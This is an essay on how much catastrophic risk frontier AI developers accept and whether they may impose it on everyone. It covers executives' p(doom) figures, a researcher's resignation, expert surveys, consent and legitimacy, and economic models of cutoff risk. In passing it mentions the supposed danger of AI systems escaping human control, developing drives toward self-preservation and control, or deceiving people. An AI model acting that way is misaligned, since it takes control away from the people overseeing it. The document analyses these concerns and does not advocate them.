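# The risk appetite of AI developers and whether they may accept catastrophic risk for everyone

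## Estimating a risk, accepting it and imposing it on others

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work. Several of their leaders and researchers think there is at least a one-in-ten chance that this effort will end in human extinction or a disaster of similar size, but they continue the work. Critics and defenders of the companies argue about whether going ahead is the right choice and whether the developers are entitled to make it for everybody else.

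The matter drew wide attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but he did not resign. Both men take the danger seriously but acted in opposite ways, so the size of the risk cannot be the only thing that determines how a person responds to it.

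### What a catastrophe estimate covers

A catastrophe estimate, which researchers often call p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. The number means little unless the speaker names the event and the period. Hubinger's figure refers to the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people would survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists both under the heading of "doom", along with engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and systems that escape human control. Ranking the two men by their percentages would therefore mean comparing different events.

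These numbers are also judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The Next Web points out that many serious researchers give a far lower figure than Hubinger's. Estimates can differ this widely even for machines that engineers understand well. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they estimated about 1 in 100 launches. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recalls the episode in a discussion of AI risk. If the engineers were right, anyone who approved a launch based on the managers' figure was taking a risk a thousand times larger than they thought, however cautious they were.

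### From an estimate to a choice

Suppose a person scores the possible outcomes on a single scale. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *S* the value of success and *F* the value of failure. Let *A* be the value of abstaining, which already allows for whatever dangers remain if nobody builds the technology. Someone who goes by averages will proceed when

(1 − *p*)*S* + *pF* > *A*,

which is the same as saying that *p* must lie below (*S* − *A*)/(*S* − *F*). This threshold is the person's cutoff risk: the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still choose to proceed.

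In an invented example, Ben scores abstaining at 100, success at 125 and extinction at 0, so the highest chance of extinction he would accept is 25/125, or 20%. Anna gives abstaining and success the same scores, but she also counts the generations who would never live and scores extinction at −2,375, which lowers her limit to 25/2,500, or 1%. Both put the chance of extinction at 10%, so Ben goes ahead and Anna refuses.

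Carla shares all of Ben's scores and therefore his cutoff of 20%. She has looked at the same evidence and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so she refuses, as Anna does. If safety tests persuaded everyone that the risk was 5%, Carla would accept it but Anna would still refuse.

The cutoff also depends on the value of abstaining, which is easy to overlook. If Ben decided that a world without advanced AI was worse than he had assumed and scored it at 80, his cutoff would rise to 36%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his case on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, so launching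 it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%. He counts only people who are already alive, so a reader who also cares about unborn generations, as Anna does, has no reason to adopt that cutoff.

Under the formula, a gamble is worth its average outcome, but most people don't value gambles that way. Bostrom gives the example of a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you at once on tails. The average number of years is the same whether or not you play, and adding one bonus year for heads would make playing better on average. Few people would play even then, because of their risk attitude, which is how they weigh possible losses against possible gains, as distinct from how likely they think each is. Risk attitude can change the cutoff greatly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) held the promised economic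 growth fixed and raised only the assumed aversion to risk, and the cutoff fell from 35% to about 2%.

A person's or an organisation's risk appetite is the amount of risk they are willing to take for the benefits they expect. It is a looser notion than the cutoff, which puts a number on that amount for one particular decision. Risk appetite reflects the expected benefits as much as any liking for risk, so a company may have a large one simply because its staff expect a great deal from success.

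Readers easily confuse the highest risk a person would accept with that person's estimate of the risk. In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, asked in *Should GPT exist?* what chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this the "Faust parameter" and said that his own might be as high as 0.02. Some readers thought he was predicting a 2% chance of disaster, and he corrected them in a second essay, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. There he also estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, and this figure was about 2% too. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was much higher.

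A cutoff must also specify whether it applies to each model or to AI development as a whole. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than even. Someone who finds a 2% risk tolerable for AI development as a whole should therefore accept only a much smaller risk from each release.

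A single developer's actions don't directly reveal its cutoff. The formula compares a world with the technology to a world without it, but one company can't bring about the second by stopping. Suppose its leaders believe that the risk is 10% if they take part and 12% if they leave the field to less careful rivals. They could then keep building even with a cutoff of 1%, meaning that they would forbid the technology altogether if they had the power to. Whether or not such beliefs are true, they mean that nobody can infer a person's risk appetite just from the fact that the person keeps working on the technology.

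A common complaint about AI developers is that they are unrepresentative of the people whose lives they put at stake. This could mean that their beliefs differ, because they think catastrophe is less likely than other people do, the benefits are larger, or stopping is more futile. It could also mean that they agree with everyone else about the odds and the stakes but are more willing to take risks. Or their values may differ, meaning what they count as a gain or a loss and how much. For example, Aaronson would accept some risk of extinction for the sake of knowledge, while many people would presumably accept none for that reason. Bostrom adds that some people may have personal reasons for wanting superintelligence sooner, such as glory, profit or influence.

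It matters which of these someone has in mind. Unusual beliefs can be correct, and *Challenger*'s engineers judged the risk better than their managers did, so a difference in beliefs calls first for evidence. But evidence will not settle whether a cure for ageing would justify a one-in-fifty chance of extinction, and a developer's technical knowledge gives them no special standing on that question.

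### Taking a risk and imposing it

Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a possible harm they have not agreed to bear. A test pilot who flies an experimental aircraft accepts a risk, because she has chosen the work, knows roughly what the odds are and can refuse the flight. An airline that carries passengers in the same aircraft without telling them the odds imposes the risk on them. The pilot of that flight would die along with her passengers if it crashed, so her willingness to fly is good evidence that she believes the gamble is worthwhile, but not that the passengers agreed to it. AI developers are in the pilot's position, since they and their families would also die in any extinction they caused.

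Axios makes a similar comparison, imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A passenger who heard that could still get off. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

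Imposing a risk is not always wrong. Every driver endangers pedestrians a little, and a society that forbade this could not function. People usually do not choose the larger hazards they face. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied gas plant, in which its neighbours mostly have no say, with the danger from a fatty diet, which is more nearly a matter of choice. One group often bears a risk that another controls. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found this pattern for AI and noted that it also holds for aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is exposed and engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for prevention. The study also notes that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

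The comparison with aircraft and medicines fits extinction poorly in several ways. People who distrust a new airliner can take the train, but nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species. An airline's insurers pay the families of the dead. A developer could in principle pay people in advance for bearing a risk of extinction, but afterwards nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Investigators can also learn from crashes and report to people who will fly again, as the commission that examined the *Challenger* disaster did. Lesser failures and near misses may teach developers something about the odds of extinction, but nobody would survive to learn from extinction itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) rejects the analogy with a drug's side effects for related reasons, because the harm would be global and permanent. It argues that the risk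 of extinction should be below about 0.001% per century before the benefits of AI can justify it.

Jones's model treats a disaster certain to kill a random tenth of humanity and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because a person who cares only about her own survival has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and that taking this feeling seriously could lower the cutoff. The expected number of deaths is the same, about 800 million, but the first disaster would leave more than seven billion survivors and extinction would leave none. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse must value something besides individual odds of survival, such as later generations or the continuation of what people have built.

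### Being right and having the right to decide

Justification here means having good reasons to think a decision is the right one. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, whether or not it is the best decision. For example, a surgeon may have good reasons to operate but no right to do so if a competent patient refuses.

In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1905, a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. She sued, claiming that he had badly damaged her hearing and had acted without her consent. Judge Brown accepted that the surgeon had operated skilfully and that the operation was of a generally beneficial kind. He held that it was still wrongful if she had not consented and there was no emergency,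 and he left those questions to a jury. He quoted a legal treatise according to which the patient must be the "final arbiter" of whether to take her chances with the operation or without it.

The patient's own family doctor was in the room and raised no objection to the change of plan. Brown did not think this settled the matter, since nothing showed that the patient had authorised her doctor to agree to a different operation. An expert's approval is not the patient's consent, even when she trusts the expert. But Brown told the lower court to consider the operation's benefit and the surgeon's good faith when it set the damages, so both could reduce what he owed for operating without her consent.

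Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to undergo a risky operation. The comparison supports his claim that abstaining has dangers of its own, which concerns whether the risk is justified. In the analogy, however, the patient decides whether to take it. A reader commenting on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum objects that the calculation ignores the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner choose. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also faults Bostrom for leaving out consent. Neither objection is about the arithmetic. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

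Political philosophers draw the same distinction for governments. *Justification and Legitimacy* (A. John Simmons, 1999) is the standard statement of it. A contributor to the *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* writes that a state could be justified in everything it does and still lack legitimacy, and that a legitimate state can do things that are impermissible. But according to Matt Sleat's *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought* (2015), many contemporary liberals equate a state's legitimacy with its being sufficiently just, a view he rejects. If they were right, someone might have the authority to make a decision about AI just because the decision was good enough. The ear case makes that hard to believe, at least where the decision concerns somebody else's body.

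Whether people have consented to a risk is a separate question from whether it is wise to take. A patient can consent to a useless operation, and a properly elected government might likewise approve a reckless AI project. Conversely, even if developers have no right to gamble with other people's lives, stopping would not necessarily turn out best. The comparison with surgery is limited because AI puts far more people at risk. The surgeon in St Paul could have waited for one woman to wake up and asked her, but eight billion people will not all give the same answer, and, as Häggström concedes, giving each of them a veto would amount to a ban.

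## What AI leaders and researchers have said about the risk, and what they did

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They agreed that the world should give the danger of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. The statement gave no probability and did not commit the signatories to stop building AI. The percentages now in circulation come mostly from interviews and conference appearances, where a journalist asked for a number and the speaker seldom defined the event it referred to.

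### Dario Amodei's 10 to 25%

Amodei has put numbers on the risk since at least July 2023, when a journalist at a conference asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023). He had just described dangers ranging from biased output to systems that nobody can stop, so his estimate could cover many of them. He added that it was "incumbent on us" to prevent the bad outcome. Anthropic, which had raised $450 million two months earlier, continued its work.

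In September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity, while Windows Central's account of the same conversation, *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, linked the figure to job losses and threats to national security. Amodei's answer was broad enough to include misuse and economic upheaval as well as loss of control, so it can't be taken as his estimate of the chance of extinction. The two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling future, and he can hardly have meant that literally. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, he still thought the benefits outweighed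 the risks.

Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg film. The journalist Emily Chang said he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at 10 to 25%, and asked whether something Anthropic built could cause it. Amodei said he hoped not, and did not dispute the figure or the description. He said the danger came from the technology itself and from the many countries and companies that could build it. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still can't guarantee that its planes will never crash. In the extended version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he argued that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it.

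His range barely moved in three years, although AI changed enormously and Anthropic became one of the leading developers. Perhaps the good and bad news cancelled out, or perhaps the number reflects a general level of worry and he doesn't recalculate it when new evidence arrives. His tone did change. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a September 2026 CBS News interview, he called for the industry to slow down.

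### Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman

Musk, who runs the frontier developer xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2023 he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, but he gave no percentage. In 2024 he put the chance of a vaguer outcome, that AI "goes bad", at 10 to 20%. The 2023 and 2024 remarks appear in a collection of company statements that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, updated in late 2025.

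In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk predicted that AI would most likely turn out well. He said he had also "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". No other remark by the head of a frontier developer comes so close to openly accepting the risk, but it has two plausible readings. Musk may have meant that he would choose to run the risk to see the outcome, a reason few of the other people at risk would share. Or he may believe that advanced AI is coming whatever he does, and was describing how he made peace with it. The word "reconciled" fits the second reading better, although his own company was building the technology.

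Pichai, the head of Google, has given no number. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, he suggested that the biggest risk could be missing out. Later that year he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he reasoned that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. So by "underlying" risk he seems to mean the chance of disaster if nobody responds, and he seems to be optimistic about the risk that remains after people respond. A figure like Hubinger's presumably already accounts for people's response, so it isn't comparable to Pichai's "underlying" risk. Pichai's optimism also depends on people noticing the danger while they can still act on it.

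Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, and urged senators to license the most powerful systems. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". By September 2026 he was warning that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). None of these statements contains a usable probability. Altman's warnings became milder and then stronger again, while OpenAI kept training more capable models.

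| Speaker and role | Date | Estimate | Event and period | What the speaker did next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI | 2015 | No number; "probably, most likely" | "The end of the world"; no period | Helped to found OpenAI that December | Future of Life Institute |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | July 2023 | 10% or 20% | "This will go wrong"; no period | Led Anthropic to a valuation of nearly $1 trillion by mid-2026 | Oreskovic |
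| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad"; no period | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | 2025 | No number; "pretty high" | Underlying risk of doom; no period | Continued to lead Google as it developed its Gemini models | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | Built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and restricted access to it | Axios |
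| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | "Civilizational collapse", in the interviewer's words; no period | Called for a slowdown in September; Anthropic sought a stock-market listing | *Inside Anthropic* |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Stayed at Anthropic | The Next Web |

Hubinger is the only speaker in the table who gave a number for a specific event in a specific period, and he does not run a company.

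### A resignation and two replies

Hubinger was replying to a post on X from 8 September 2026 in which Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. The post received more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon had worked for three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. A reporter who had interviewed him said on TPT, a public television station, that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

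Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, but for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no competitor to behave as responsibly as they would. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of his post. The Next Web reports that he also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to proceed. This objection concerns their legitimacy, so better safety work would not answer it.

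Besides giving a percentage, Hubinger wrote in his reply that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety research teams, added in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, but he gave no probability. He said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that in late August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

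Two claims in these posts affect how far the public estimates can be trusted. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, which quotes both, adds that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months. If this is accurate, the published estimates are too low. But Coxon and Marks both worked at the company best known for worrying about AI, and they could not speak for every developer.

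Critics suspect the opposite bias, arguing that talk of extinction advertises how powerful a product is. Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon explained in Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but calling a company irresponsible is unlikely to raise its value. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the odds. Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing comparable. But the advertising theory doesn't easily explain Hubinger's post, since few companies would choose to advertise that they have no plan for their central safety problem.

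Coxon's case for leaving Anthropic rested mainly on how he expected people to behave under pressure. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He thought his colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on.

Other insiders with similar fears made different choices. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board the week Coxon resigned. Axios reported that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could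 die" if that happened.

By late October, Anthropic had warned investors in the filing for its listing that the dangers of its technology include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts almost 70,000 words in the filing's section on risk, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. Companies must disclose material risks before they sell shares to the public, and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits, so the length reflects legal caution as well as alarm.

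### What surveys of researchers found

People who post about extinction or answer questions on stage are a small and unusual group. Surveys reach many researchers who would never have volunteered an estimate of the risk, although they can still choose not to reply.

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about extinction in several wordings. One version asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Respondents were divided, since half answered 5% or less and the other half must therefore have averaged at least 27%. Quoting only the median hides a large group whose estimates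 were as high as Amodei's or higher.

Nolan recounts a smaller survey from 2022 in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified loss of control over advanced AI as the cause. An outcome can't be more probable from one particular cause than from any cause, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered each version. Either is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

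The choice of respondents can matter even more. Kestin and Soares put almost the same question to people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, adding the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees fell between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to hear Soares present the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think. Surveys of AI researchers may have a milder selection bias in either direction, because worried researchers may be more likely to respond and people who expect disaster may avoid the profession.

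*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. The first group regards AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second group expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so some respondents who thought the risks were overstated still considered them a reason for concern.

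Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The options were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while respondents from industry were more divided. Those who wanted the technology soon agreed more strongly that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. This suggests that many people who want the technology soon think the risk is low, and may not be unusually willing to accept a high one.

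The evidence for that is weak. Only about one person in ten replied, and fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. He also found that the least worried respondents knew the fewest AI safety concepts. He argues that the concepts should therefore be taught better, but people who are already worried may be more likely to seek them out.

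*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views. The participants came from 37 countries and considered 24 kinds of risk over five years, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). On current trends, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A chart in Scribner's article shows dangerous AI capabilities highest at 21.5%, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The percentages can't be added together because the categories overlap.

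These figures look similar to Hubinger's but describe a much smaller event. In the study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. An expert could therefore expect several AI catastrophes in this sense and still think extinction very unlikely.

The experts also estimated the risks assuming companies and governments took reasonable, cost-effective precautions, and only five stayed above 10%. An estimate of AI risk is thus partly a prediction of how carefully developers and regulators will behave, and developers can influence whether their own estimates come true.

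None of these surveys can settle whether the people building frontier AI differ from other experts. Field had too few industry respondents, and the Delphi study reported only aggregate results.

### Low estimates, silence and missing limits

Amodei's range is not the industry's shared view. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, has called fears of extinction "complete B.S." and considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, takes the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously but treats deception by AI systems as a more theoretical, long-term problem. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, compares the risks of AI with climate change and asks for the same urgency, but he gives no percentage in the remarks that the Future of Life Institute collected.

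The leaders of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud rarely discuss extreme risks in public. Their silence is hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese government has reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Zhang Peng, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, has given no estimate of the risk either, but in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The first condition is about whether going ahead would be justified. Few heads of AI companies have endorsed anything like the second, which is about whether it would be legitimate.

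People who estimate the risk disagree about how reliable the numbers are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, repeated his estimate of 10 to 20% in August 2026 and said in the same interview that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios suggests that people inside a company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But a company still needs some figure to weigh the danger against the benefits, and an estimate based on ignorance could as easily be far too low as far too high.

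All these statements concern how likely a catastrophe is, and hardly anyone adds how likely it would have to be before they stopped. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is a rare exception. Among the heads of frontier developers, Amodei has come closest to giving a limit. When he compared Anthropic to a safer airline, Chang pointed out that he wouldn't board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right," he replied. "25% is too high." If he meant this to apply to AI too, his cutoff is below the top of his own range. He told Chang that the goal was to make the probability "much, much lower", but he didn't say how low it would have to be for him to think the risk acceptable.

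## How much risk a decision to proceed implies

Developers rarely state their cutoffs, but economists have tried to calculate a reasonable one. They use how much people gain from extra wealth and how much they pay to avoid dying to work out the highest risk of extinction that faster growth would justify. In principle, the calculation can also be done in reverse. Someone who goes ahead while believing that the risk is 25% seems to have a cutoff of at least 25%, which ought to reveal something about their attitude to risk.

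### How quickly wealth loses its value

The most important number in these models is the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 a year or from $2 million to $4 million. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much.

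Suppose a coin flip would double your consumption for life on heads and reduce it for life on tails. With γ = 1, you would take the bet as long as the reduction was less than half. With γ = 2, you would accept a reduction of at most a third, and with γ = 3, about a quarter.

When γ is above 1, the gains from successive doublings shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, so even infinite wealth can't raise wellbeing above a certain level. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) illustrates this by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but more years in which to enjoy a high standard of living.

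### Running AI until the danger outweighs the growth

Jones circulated his model of the trade-off as a working paper in 2023 and published it a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest version, a society chooses *T*, the number of years for which it runs a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year brings a probability δ that the AI ends the world. If consumption per person starts at *c*₀, then after *T* years it has risen to

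*c* = *c*₀ exp(*gT*),

and the probability that anyone is alive to enjoy it has fallen to

exp(−δ*T*).

Jones simplifies the mathematics by assuming that all the growth and all the danger come at once. The survivors then consume *c* every year forever.

Let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. The society wants to maximize exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*). The best stopping point depends on *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*), the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, where *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption.

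Running the AI for another year puts every future year of life at risk with probability δ, so the expected cost is δ × *v*(*c*) for each of those years. The benefit is that consumption in each of them rises by a fraction *g*. The society should therefore continue while δ × *v*(*c*) is smaller than *g*, and stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

Population size and the rate at which people discount the future affect the cost and the benefit equally, so neither changes how the two compare.

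Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is around $40,000.

In his main example, the AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, so *g*/δ is 10. At the start, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so the society should switch the AI on. As people grow richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should switch the AI off once *v* rises from 6 to 10.

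How soon that happens depends on γ. At γ = 1, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to lift *v* from 6 to 10. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 33%. At γ = 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 if *c*₀ is set at 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The society stops after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction. At γ = 3, it stops after less than two and a half years, at a risk of 2%.

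The 33% is the risk under the best plan, which is slightly different from the highest risk a person would accept. On the model's scale, a person with γ = 1 scores life today at 6, life with 55 times the consumption at 10 and extinction at 0. If the only choice were between today's world and the 55-fold increase, this person would accept an extinction risk of up to 4/10, or 40%.

If the annual danger is 2%, *g*/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6. An extra year of AI would bring an expected loss worth 12% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so the best choice is never to start, whatever the value of γ. Someone with log utility goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none because of a change in the annual risk that nobody could measure. Jones says he made up both danger levels. His growth rate is deliberately generous, at five times the US average over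 150 years.

### A single gamble, and the exception for longer lives

Jones's second model avoids the need to guess the annual danger. Society either adopts AI or does without it for ever, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. If *U*₀ is the total discounted wellbeing of everyone in that world and *U*ₐᵢ is the total in a world where AI succeeds, the cutoff risk is

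1 − *U*₀/*U*ₐᵢ.

This is the general formula for a cutoff with extinction scored at zero. The table gives the results for four versions of success.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

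At γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does. The average American today already has a wellbeing of 6 on a scale that stops at 7, so more money can add at most 1. At γ = 1 or below, wellbeing has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and he notes that many economists focus on values of γ above 1.

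Longer lives change the answer far more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, even a person with γ = 3 should accept a 26.5% chance of extinction. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of a 1% death rate, so the combined rate is 2% without AI. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. A 25% risk of losing that larger future exactly cancels the gain, and the growth in consumption justifies the small remaining risk.

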